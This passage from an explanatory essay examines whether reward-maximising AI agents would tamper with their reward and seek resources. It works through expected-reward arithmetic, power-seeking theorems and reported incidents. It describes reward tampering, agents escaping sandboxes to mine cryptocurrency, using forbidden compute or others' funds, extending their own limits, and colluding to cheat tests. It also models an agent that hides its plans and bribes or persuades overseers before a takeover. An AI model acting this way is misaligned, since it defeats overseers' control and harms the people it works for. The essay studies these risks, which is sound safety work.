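1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and does so at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well it has to guess early on what earns points in each new game.
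2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty. It understands the value of information, and tests its hypotheses when a test is worth the cost.
3. The agent doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that separate the two models are cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some course of action would let it take control of its reward and stop anyone from interfering, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it.
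6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The agent runs the experiment, and so arrives at the proximal model, if the first four assumptions hold. If the last two also hold, it successfully acts on that model and, Cohen argues, competes with people for energy to keep its reward secure.

The learning stage depends mostly on the third assumption. Suppose that an agent uses AIXI's weights and considers only the two models, that a test would lose it 1 unit of reward, and that controlling the signal would gain it an extra 0.3 a step. If the proximal model takes one more bit to describe than the distal one, it starts with a probability of one in three, and the expected gain makes up for the lost reward within 10 steps. If it takes 20 more bits, its probability is about one in a million, and the agent needs a horizon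 of about 3.5 million steps for the test to be worthwhile.

Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler idea than "I am on planet Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it records a win". A rational chess agent would spend no time on the second idea, and could hardly run the test by moving pawns anyway. He thinks an agent that works in the wider world is different, because its job requires a detailed model of cameras and computers. Once it has that model, the idea that its reward follows the camera adds little complexity. In an article in The Decoder, he and Hutter state the condition that the agent has no "strong innate convictions" about such details. This condition seems to hold for an agent like AIXI, but how far it holds for other agents depends on how they form their convictions.

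The fifth and sixth assumptions affect whether the agent prefers the button at all, as well as how badly things turn out. The warehouse agent earns 0.7 a step by working. If it seizes the button, gets 1.0 a step for a while and is then switched off for good, it comes out ahead only if it holds the button for more than 70% of its remaining horizon. An agent that expects the supervisor to react within the hour therefore expects more reward from delivering parcels. When the Hear This Idea interviewers asked Cohen whether a moderately capable agent might cause a smaller disaster in the same way, he was doubtful, because an agent that does something alarming without being able to prevent the response would be making a poor choice by its own standards.

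We should therefore expect weaker agents to behave well, apart from tampering that nobody would notice. This prediction is hard to test, because an agent that wants to deliver parcels would also behave well.

### "A clever agent would know what we meant"

An agent clever enough to seize the button would probably also understand what the button is for, just as a student who buys the answers to an exam knows that the examiners meant to test understanding. The warehouse agent might be able to write a faultless account of what the company wants, including things the company hadn't thought of. But a reward maximiser chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, not the one that best fits this account. Even if it is completely certain that the supervisor wants parcels on shelves, working is still worth 0.7 a step and holding the button 1.0.

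*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers having AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like, so that it works out what they value and they don't have to write it down. AIXI would learn a good deal about the programmers, but it would also use its intelligence to get control of the button, because controlling the signal brings more reward than working out what they want. What it learned about them would help it do this, since it would know what they were likely to notice.

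Cohen points out that if we told the agent to improve the world and ignore its reward, somebody would still have to write the program that turns that text, along with the agent's actions and observations, into a choice of action. In the interview he said that he had seen no convincing proposal for doing this in the way people intend, though he didn't think it impossible. Language models do follow written instructions, but developers train them to do so, partly with reward, so whether they follow the instruction or pursue the reward depends on what training produces.

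One of the interviewers suggested a more practical remedy. During training, the designers could put paper in front of the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that these rewards don't count, for example by pressing a second button that marks a reward as false. But the second button also sends a signal, so the proximal model can be extended to include it. In the extended model, reward equals what the camera sees whenever the second button is not pressed, which fits the enlarged record perfectly. The remedy only makes the proximal model a little longer. Cohen saw some promise in this as something for researchers to investigate, because many such complications might make the proximal model so cumbersome that the agent never took it seriously.

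### The case against the assumptions

A critic should challenge the third assumption first, because even a perfectly rational agent can refuse to experiment if it starts with the wrong beliefs. Aslanides shows this with an agent that starts out almost certain that the squares around it are traps. It would lose 5 points of reward a step forever in a trap, but only 1 point a step by waiting in the corner, so it waits. There are no traps, but the agent never finds out, so it stays in the corner for the whole simulation and collects no reward. An agent equally convinced that tampering would ruin its reward would leave the button alone forever, and this would be rational given its beliefs.

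Cohen can reply that convictions this strong are unlikely to arise by accident, and that the distal model needs what he calls an enormous bias in its favour. The reply has some force for AIXI, which weights models by program length, because the proximal model isn't much longer than the distal one. A neural network has no list of weighted programs. Training shapes which explanations it favours, and the formal argument can't show how far a particular network would lean towards the task it practised on. It would be good news if training reliably produced a strong lean of this kind, because the third assumption would then fail.

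Cohen acknowledges that the second assumption can also fail, and he has designed an agent that violates it. The agent considers many models of the world and judges each plan by its worst plausible result, so it tends to avoid experiments that nobody has tried before. He says he had to design it this way deliberately, and that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would probably produce agents that do plan rationally. The assumption is therefore a forecast about what developers will build, and they could choose to build something else.

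The assumption that an agent can run experiments with little loss of reward is most plausible when nobody is watching. Taping a sheet of paper over the camera is easy, but a supervisor who finds it may well shut down the system, and the agent would then lose all its future reward. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find a test that sacrifices little reward. He grants that this assumption fails for a myopic agent, because even a short experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards, and considers one model a billion times more likely than the other, should not bother testing them.

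Finally, the experiment requires reward to keep arriving while the agent acts. If developers give rewards only during training, the deployed system can tape something over the camera and see no change in reward. Cohen answers that some valuable tasks require an agent to learn its goal as it goes along, so it has to receive feedback. He adds that this feedback doesn't have to be a number called a reward. A chatbot that treats "perfect, that's great" as evidence that it is doing the right thing could run the same test by interfering with whatever picks up those words. A chatbot that ignored all such remarks couldn't run this test, but it also couldn't use them to learn what its user wants.

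## What computing power buys a reward maximiser

The agent in Aslanides's maze ignored the blue tile until the agent was within six steps of it, because it could plan only six steps ahead. A faster computer would have let it find the tile sooner. Computing power isn't part of the formula for total reward, so a reward maximiser has a use for more of it only if it eventually brings in more reward. It can do this by improving the agent's plans, fitting more rewarded steps into the same time, storing a larger reward number, or earning money the agent can use to influence whoever controls the reward. How much hardware an agent would want depends on which of these are possible for it.

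### Better plans

Suppose the warehouse agent can choose among ten actions at each step and checks every possible sequence before it moves. Planning six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and planning nine steps ahead means checking a billion, so a thousand times more computing power lets it plan only three steps further. Real planning programs do better because they skip sequences that look unpromising, but the computing power they need still grows quickly as they look further ahead. If the shortest way to the reward button takes nine steps, the three extra steps let the agent get the maximum reward instead of whatever it earns by doing its assigned work, but they may add almost nothing if the shortest way takes twelve.

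More computing power also lets an agent compare more plans of the same length, but the gains shrink as the number of plans grows. Suppose the agent generates plans at random, each equally likely to bring an average reward anywhere between 0 and 1, and follows the best one. The best of n plans brings n/(n + 1) on average, so 9 plans give 0.9, 99 plans give 0.99 and 999 plans give 0.999. If each expansion takes 50 steps during which the agent earns nothing, going from 9 plans to 99 raises its expected total reward only if it has more than 550 steps left, and going from 99 to 999 does so only if it has more than 5,550. An agent with a finite horizon therefore eventually stops buying processors for this purpose, though a very far-sighted one may buy a great many first.

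### More steps and more copies

Total reward is summed over steps, however long each one lasts. An agent that holds its button down for a reward of 1 a step collects 60 in an hour if it takes one step a minute, and 600 if it takes ten steps a minute.

Whether the faster agent is better off by its own standards depends on its objective. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 at either speed, so speed alone adds nothing. But if the supervisor will cut the power in an hour, the slow agent's total is about 45 and the fast agent's is 99.8. Speed also helps if the designers discount by the hour instead of by the step, because the fast agent collects ten times as many rewards in each hour. An agent like AIXI, which plans for a fixed number of steps, gains nothing from taking them faster unless something might interrupt it.

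A thousand copies of the agent, each holding down its own button, receive a total reward of 1,000 per step. The original gains from this only if its objective adds up the rewards of all the copies. The standard formula contains a single stream of rewards, so an agent maximising it would make copies only to have them work for it, for example by searching for plans.

### A larger number

An agent that has taken over the memory cell holding its reward can write in any number that fits. A cell of n bits can hold whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1:

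| Size of the cell | Largest whole number |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion |
| 33 bits | about 8.6 billion |
| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8,192 bits (one kilobyte) | about 10²⁴⁶⁶ |

Each added bit doubles the largest reward the cell can hold. A gigabyte of memory could hold a number about 2.4 billion digits long, and an agent whose reward has no upper limit would have a use for every memory chip it could get. Unlike the gains from planning, the gains from adding memory never shrink. If enlarging the cell by one bit interrupts the reward for 50 steps, then the thousandth bit, like the first, is worth adding whenever the agent has more than 100 steps left. The agent would accept almost a 50% chance of losing everything in return for one more bit. For ten more bits at once, which would multiply the largest possible reward by 1,024, it would accept a 99.9% chance.

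Software can get a larger number without extra memory by reading the same 64 bits as a floating-point number. This format gives up precision for range and goes up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Changing the format raises the limit as much as adding 960 bits would.

However, if the agent's planning program reads only 32 bits of reward, any further bits the agent stores will not affect its plans. The agent could also change the program to read more bits, but it has a reason to do so only if its present objective already values numbers too large for the program to read.

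Most formal theory rules this out by capping the reward. Ring and Orseau's model and the magic box of Cohen and colleagues both give rewards between 0 and 1. The cap keeps the discounted total finite, at no more than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the reward could instead double at every step, then with a discount factor of 0.9 each term in the sum would be 1.8 times the one before, and the total would be infinite. A plan that wasted a year before the doubling began would also have an infinite total, so the agent couldn't rank the two plans by their totals. With a cap of 1, an agent that already receives 1 at every step gains nothing from a wider cell.

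Developers often cap rewards for practical reasons as well. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained one program on dozens of Atari games that scored very differently, and capped every positive reward at 1 so that the same settings would work for all of them. But a cap closes the route only if the agent maximises the capped reward. If the agent maximises the uncapped reward and the cap is just a line in the reward program, the agent can edit that line.

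### Money and influence

The warehouse agent could also use processors to earn money. If it controlled 100 of them and rented each one out for $2 an hour, it would make $4,800 a day. It could offer the supervisor a share for pressing the button more generously, or hire somebody to get into the back office. It could instead use the processors to work out which messages the supervisor finds most persuasive.

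This is the least direct route, and the supervisor may refuse the bribe, take it and do nothing, or report it. But it can work even when the agent has no access to the button, the cable or the code, because somebody must have access to them. The household robot that took its owner's records hostage also relied on influence, but it spent nothing.

If the reward is capped, better plans and money help the agent raise the signal to its maximum and keep it there. How much more hardware the agent would want after that is a separate question.

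### The argument that resources serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly every goal, not just reward, gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. Unless its designers take special care, he wrote, a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Any computation or physical action takes space, time, matter and energy, and with more of these the robot can play better chess. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that an agent will have them unless something counteracts them, so a designer could in principle remove them.

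The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. In one of his examples, an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, converts the Solar System into computing hardware, including the Earth and the people who wanted the answer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had suggested a similar scenario earlier. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such consequences, but this doesn't test Bostrom's argument, which concerns an agent with no other goal and enough power to do as it likes.

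An agent with a modest goal may keep acting after it has succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his argument for this with the example of an agent that only has to make ten paperclips. After making them, it can still become more certain that there really are ten, and by its own standards this is always better than doing nothing.

Suppose an agent will get a reward of 1 if there are exactly ten paperclips, and is 99.9% sure that there are. Building a better counting machine would make it 99.99% sure, which raises its expected reward by 0.0009. If building the machine takes away none of its reward, the agent should build it, and then a better one, but if building it takes away even 0.001, the agent should not build it. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the agent giving up almost no reward to get resources. That might be true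 of an agent that can take whatever it wants, but an agent that has to give up reward for resources will stop much earlier. The guide also lists other conditions that give an agent less reason to gather a lot of resources, including short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil.

The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, so intelligence doesn't imply a wish to take over the world. Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, but his argument doesn't require an urge to dominate. The warehouse agent would acquire processors as a means to its goal, just as a haulage firm buys lorries. Pinker's objection is stronger against the assumption that somebody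 will build an agent that pursues a single goal without limit, since few people or companies pursue goals that way.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple example, an agent can either walk into a dead end and stay there for ever, or walk to a junction that leads to three rooms and stay for ever in whichever room it picks. The dead end and the three rooms each give a different reward per step, say 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A far-sighted agent goes wherever the 0.9 is. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and in 18 of them the 0.9 is in one of the three rooms. The best policy is therefore to go to the junction in three-quarters of the possible arrangements, and the same holds for any four different rewards.

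The paper defines the power of a position as the reward per step that an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2 and the junction a power of 3/4. These values follow the same n/(n + 1) formula as the best of n plans, because an agent that can choose among more outcomes tends to get a better one.

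The theorems extend this to any world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Suppose the possibilities one choice leaves open include a copy of all those another choice leaves open. Then for any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make the first choice at least as likely to be optimal. Some of the results also require the agent to give distant rewards almost full weight. Being switched off usually resembles the dead end, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. One of the paper's examples is *Pac-Man*, where being eaten by a ghost ends the game and rules out all other outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later showed that many non-optimal decision rules have the same tendency.

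More processors often put an agent in a position like the junction, because they let it carry out plans that it otherwise couldn't. But the theorems count arrangements of rewards, so they don't establish whether a particular agent's reward function belongs to the majority. In 6 of the 24 arrangements, the agent should walk straight into the dead end, as a reward maximiser would if its button were there. Turner and colleagues also point out that real tasks are seldom fully observable and trained policies are seldom optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

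In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to examine an agent with random desires. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including gathering resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Acquiring resources can close off choices as well as open them, so a preference for more choices does not always favour it. For example, an agent caught taking its employer's processors can no longer continue as a trusted assistant.

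David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. Much of his criticism is that keeping one's options open falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity. For example, Pac-Man keeps many options open by dodging a ghost, but this isn't an attempt to control the maze.

These objections weaken general predictions about AI more than they weaken predictions about a reward maximiser. Turner's team and Gallow had to average over possible goals because they wanted conclusions about agents whose goals nobody knows. We know that a reward maximiser's goal is a high reward signal. Whether it should acquire hardware depends on how that signal works, whether the signal has a cap, and what the agent risks by trying. Averaging over other goals does little to help answer that question.

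### ROME and the diverted processors

The most widely reported case of an AI agent diverting computing power comes from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built ROME, a language model that writes software and does other tasks by running commands on a computer. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted each task in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems.

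Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform huge numbers of calculations to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the commands. It had breached its sandbox, connected to an outside computer, and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

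*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action helps with a goal and a side effect needn't help with anything. According to the same passage, no prompt had asked for mining and the tasks didn't require it. Coins in an outside account wouldn't help a program pass its tests, and the mining took processors away from training. The description of the incident doesn't compare the rewards of episodes with and without mining, so it gives no evidence that mining raised the reward. It also doesn't show what ROME would have done with the money.

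Other explanations are at least as plausible. ROME had learned from about a million code repositories and from records of people working at the command line, and it may have reproduced commands it saw there. Reinforcement learning could then have made the habit more common even if it was useless, because training can strengthen actions that contributed nothing to a successful attempt. ROME's training method gave credit to separate stretches of an attempt, which should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it. Nobody has published a test of either explanation.

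Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the ROME case with the warning that powerful AI systems will seek power whatever their mission. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the researchers had tightened restrictions and changed the training in response, and that neither they nor Alibaba had immediately answered its questions. ROME is good evidence that an agent in training can divert hardware without being asked. But the mining would count as an instrumental goal only if it served some further goal, and nobody has identified one.

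### Agents that extended their own limits

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built a system that uses language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) reports that when experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until someone stepped in. Reward doesn't directly explain either event, because the language models weren't learning from a reward while they worked. Extending the limit would have helped the system finish its experiment. The runaway copies didn't help with the task and look like an ordinary programming error.

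OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a security exercise in which the computer the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found that it could reach the system running the exercise, and used this access to start a new copy of the target that output the answer the exercise scored. OpenAI said the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible, and saw elements of instrumental convergence in this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has highlighted a similar case with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model ran out of paid computing credits during an evaluation, found free computing power online although it recognised that the instructions forbade this, and went on to pass. A reward maximiser would behave as these models did, but so would a model that was too eager to finish its task.

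Slashdot's *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum to Finish a Coding Task* (2026) reports that during training, where a reward was at stake, an OpenAI research model used somebody else's wallet without permission on a test version of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the model wrote a script to look for accounts whose recovery phrases were public, and took funds to pay for "gas", the network's fee for processing transactions. The model was therefore buying computation with stolen money, in a small way. Slashdot quotes OpenAI as explaining that the model went by its own estimate of the harm and didn't wait for the owner to agree. Reward explains this case much better than it explains ROME's mining, because the model needed the fee to complete a training task. Still, it took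 the money for one purpose, and the reports don't describe it building up a reserve.

The largest incident of 2026 comes closer to the general accumulation of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on a security test, and some 700 joined an attack on another company's systems. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026). The prospect of a better score explains most of this. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in a podcast interview in September that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it might be useful to the group in some general way. They had no specific plan for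 how it would help them cheat. Because the agents could read one another's messages, a few may have started the idea and the rest copied it, so the number who took part is weak evidence of how often an agent would think of it alone.

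## Whether an agent that controls its reward stops or keeps expanding

The OpenAI agents in the July incident still needed a better score, so extra infrastructure might have helped them. Suppose instead that the warehouse agent already controls its reward. One robot arm rests on the button, and the reward is 1, the maximum, at every step. Some people expect the agent to stop there, leaving the company with a useless machine but no other damage. Others expect it to keep gathering resources so that nobody can ever move the arm.

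### The case for an idle machine

The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* argues that a superintelligent agent rewarded for each paperclip it makes would increase its reward number directly instead of turning the world into paperclips, because tampering would be quicker, easier and more certain. The post expects such an agent to "brick" itself, so that it no longer responds to commands or takes an interest in anything else. Safeguards around the number would only delay this, because a cleverer agent would get past them. The AI researcher Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem" similarly holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. If this is right, tampering would make AI safer, because an agent would disable itself before it became powerful enough to hurt anyone.

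A cap on reward strengthens the case for stopping, because more parcels, processors or dollars can't raise the warehouse agent's reward above 1. Expanding could even cause the agent to lose the button, if a break-in at the power station brings the police to the back office. Aslanides's maze agent was in much the same position once it reached the blue tile.

But nothing in the maze could take the reward away. In the warehouse, the supervisor will eventually come to find out why the parcels have stopped. The agent can still raise its expected total reward by making the supervisor less likely to move the arm.

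A reward maximiser wouldn't deliberately edit its own planning program to predict a 100% chance of keeping the button, even though that would be far easier than outwitting the supervisor. It would have to judge the edit using its current program, which would estimate that the supervisor was as likely to come as before and that the agent would be less prepared for him. The agent might make the edit by accident if it found a variable that tracked its reward and didn't realise that the variable was part of its own planning software. An agent that broke its planning this way could go idle. Its developers would probably then scrap it and try another design, so they could not rely on the same accident to protect them the next time.

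### Reward and survival

Ring and Orseau extended their delusion box model to an agent that can lose its reward. In the extended model, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's program. They considered a simple case in which the only possible programs are the agent's original program and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.

They compare the reward maximiser with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 if it isn't. The reward maximiser sets the box to give a constant reward of 1, so it gets 1 while its program is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. The two agents score the same in every possible future and look equally far ahead, so an optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box acts exactly like the survival agent.

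This argument covers an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it. The agent must also be able to watch for danger while the box is running, which their goal-seeking agent can't do. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

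Which of these the agent chooses matters a great deal to people. A survival agent might be timid. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the agent comes to believe that an action will delete its program for one step. It then never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless. So the survival result is evidence that the agent would care what happens to it, but it doesn't show that the agent would take over anything. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the power-seeking theorems.

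### Goals that look finished

Bostrom expects an agent that controls its reward to keep expanding far beyond what it needs to survive. John Danaher's summary of his argument, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes an AI that aims to maximise its discounted future reward. The AI seizes its reward circuit and clamps the signal at full strength, then takes control of all available resources to keep it there. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", because the agent builds far more than its goal seems to require.

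The comparison with addiction can support either side. In *Can artificial intelligence become addicted?*, Moynihan and Sandberg ask whether an AI with a pleasure lever would become a "super-junkie" that forgets its main purpose. Danaher uses the comparison to explain Bostrom's view, thinking of the time, effort and ingenuity that addicts put into getting their next dose.

One remedy would be to give the agent a goal it can finish, such as making at least a million paperclips. Bostrom replies, as he does for a goal of ten paperclips, that the agent could never be completely certain it had finished. Another would be to let the agent stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom answers that it might still choose a way of reaching 95% that no person would have thought of. This second reply is weaker because it gives no reason for the agent to continue past the threshold.

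An agent that holds down its reward button has its reward now, but it never reaches a threshold at which its future reward is certain. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom writes that this kind of doubt could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit if doing so had "no relevant cost", though the benefit of each further check to reduce the doubt would shrink steeply.

Cohen and Hutter apply the same reasoning to energy in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Their agent controls what its camera sees and tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 for ever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, cosmic rays or "meddling humans" will damage the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and the University of Oxford adds that this would leave us none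 for growing food. All this assumes that the agent could win that competition.

Even an agent that goes idle could leave another active agent behind, so switching it off might come too late. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes an agent that secretly sets up a helper program to secure its reward. If somebody unplugged the original agent, the helper would keep guarding the reward channel of a computer that was no longer running.

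### What a safer button is worth

A short calculation shows how much the agent gains by guarding its button. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at every step while it holds the button, and at each step there is a chance h that it loses the button for good and gets nothing afterwards. The reward two steps from now counts for γ² because of discounting, and the agent has a chance of (1 − h)² of still being there to collect it. Adding up all the steps gives

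expected total = 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

| Chance of losing the button at each step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.91 | 91.0 | 909 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.99 | 99.0 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10.00 | 100.0 | 9,901 |

If the agent can cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, its expected total rises almost elevenfold when γ is 0.9999, but by less than 1% when γ is 0.9. The far-sighted agent would accept a 91% chance of immediately losing everything for that improvement, while the short-sighted agent would accept only a 0.9% chance.

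The far-sighted agent soon runs out of large gains too. Cutting the risk again, from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1 billion, adds only about 1% to its total, and the next thousandfold cut adds about 0.001%. Whether it would use every joule therefore depends on what it would have to give up or risk to get the last ones. An agent that already runs the power stations and has no rivals might give up nothing, so even a tiny gain would be enough, but an agent in the back office would have to risk a fight.

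Bostrom concludes that discounting would not eventually stop an agent from expanding, because it reduces future costs as well as future benefits. Suppose that launching a space probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings back 3 units five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 3 units are worth 1.77 at launch, so the launch is worthwhile today and will be just as worthwhile in a million steps. This argument applies to an agent that values resources in themselves, but an agent with a capped reward values them only for the risk they remove. Each new probe removes less risk than the last.

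We also need to know how long a step lasts to interpret the discount factor. When γ is 0.9999, nearly two-thirds of the largest possible total discounted reward comes from the first 10,000 steps. That is less than three hours if the agent takes one step a second, and 27 years if it takes one a day. An agent that takes one step a second therefore has good reason to guard against a supervisor who may return within a few hours, but hardly any reason to guard against an asteroid impact that may be many years away.

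A fixed horizon similarly limits the gain. An agent that counts only its next 100 rewards can expect about 95 of them when the risk at each step is 1 in 1,000, so even a perfect fortress could add only about five. If building it takes five steps without reward, the agent should not build it.

### Whether people are the threat

So far, h has combined every way of losing the button. Suppose the supervisor accounts for a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, and fires and power cuts for another 1 in 100,000. With γ at 0.9999, removing the risk from the supervisor would raise the expected total from about 900 to about 9,100. If the two risks were swapped, removing the supervisor's would raise the total by only about 8, and the agent would gain more by guarding against fires and power cuts.

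People also reduce some of the risks to the agent's reward, since they generate its electricity and repair its computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent might try to control much of the economy to secure its power supply and spare parts. But until the agent could run all this itself, harming the people who do would endanger its reward.

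The agent's easiest way to protect its reward may be to keep working. If it holds the button and does nothing else, the supervisor will soon investigate, so its risk might be 1 in 100 per step. If it also delivers the parcels, the risk might fall to 1 in 10,000. With γ at 0.9999, this raises its expected total from 99 to 5,000, and the deliveries don't reduce its reward. An agent that had seized its reward could therefore look to the company just like one that was doing its job.

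This arrangement isn't necessarily stable. The agent would still accept an almost 50% risk of losing everything if success would reduce its risk per step to 1 in 1 million. But if people already left the button alone so reliably that the risk per step was 1 in 100,000, the agent would accept only about an 8% risk of losing everything.

### Motives before the takeover

The prospect of controlling its reward can affect what an agent does before it has that control. Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a grizzly cub that performs tricks for fish but, once full-grown, can take the fish from its trainer's hands. They argue that an agent that foresaw the same opportunity would have a reason to preserve itself, hide its intentions and gather power until it had a workable plan.

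Suppose the warehouse agent receives a reward of 0.7 per step for delivering parcels as intended. If it took over successfully, it would receive 1 per step from then on. If it tried and failed, someone would switch it off permanently. An attempt today would have a 50% chance of success, but this would rise to 95% if the agent first prepared quietly for 1,000 steps while still delivering parcels as usual.

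| Plan | Expected total, γ = 0.9 | Expected total, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly for ever | 7 | 7,000 |
| Attempt a takeover today | 5 | 5,000 |
| Prepare for 1,000 steps, then attempt it | 7 | 9,262 |

The far-sighted agent should prepare and wait. About 93% of its expected total reward under that plan comes after the attempt, so the agent would lose nearly all of that total if the company discovered the plan and switched it off. This gives the agent a strong reason to deceive the supervisor long before it touches the button. The short-sighted agent gains nothing by preparing, because a reward 1,000 steps away is worth practically nothing to it.

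Waiting helps only if the agent's chance of success improves. If the company's security kept pace and that chance never rose above 70%, honest work would remain the best plan for the far-sighted agent too. Bengio and colleagues also accept that an agent which had never tampered with its reward in training would need to understand computing and machine learning well to foresee that tampering would work. They think it is dangerous to rely on AI systems continuing to lack this understanding, particularly since AI companies are trying to make their systems better at AI research.

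### An agent that is already well paid

The threshold is 70% because the agent gets a reward of 0.7 by working, so developers could raise the threshold by increasing that reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a similar approach, which is a conditional version of the reassuring view. Developers would give an AI nearly the maximum reward for each task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. The AI would then gain from a takeover only if its chance of winning were higher than roughly the chance that the developers would keep rewarding it. For example, if it gets 99% of the maximum reward and is 90% sure that the rewards will continue, it would need a chance of success above 89%.

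Redwood Research doesn't expect that giving an AI the reward it wants would restrain one vastly more powerful than humanity. A weaker AI might still attempt a takeover because it overestimated its chances or didn't trust the developers to keep providing reward. The method works best for an AI that wants a high score on its current task, which developers can provide using almost no resources. An AI that wants reward forever is harder to satisfy, because nobody can guarantee reward that far ahead.

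### What each prediction assumes

We should expect an agent that controls its reward to go idle only if it gives little weight to the distant future, faces no threat it could reduce, would lose more by expanding than it would gain, or has damaged its own ability to plan. Any one of these conditions would be enough. Capping the reward would not by itself make the agent idle, because it could still try to stay at the cap longer.

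The prediction of unlimited expansion holds only if the agent cares about reward far into the future, recognises what could interrupt it, has a way of taking control that is likely to succeed, and loses almost nothing by continuing to expand. In his essay, Cohen is confident about most of this. Using deliberately optimistic figures, he gives only a 10% chance that at least one of his argument's six assumptions would fail for every dangerously advanced agent that careless developers might run. This is his personal judgement, and he limits it to agents capable of taking over the world, which he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to be. He also expects many developers to want agents that plan over the long term, which would make the short-sighted agents in these calculations less common.

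## Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

Every calculation so far has started from an agent that already maximises its reward. Developers seldom build such an agent directly. They use reward to adjust a neural network, which might produce an agent that pursues reward, an agent that cares about parcels, or a bundle of habits with no overall goal. If training doesn't produce an agent that pursues reward, much of the argument about the button doesn't apply.

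### What a reward does to a policy

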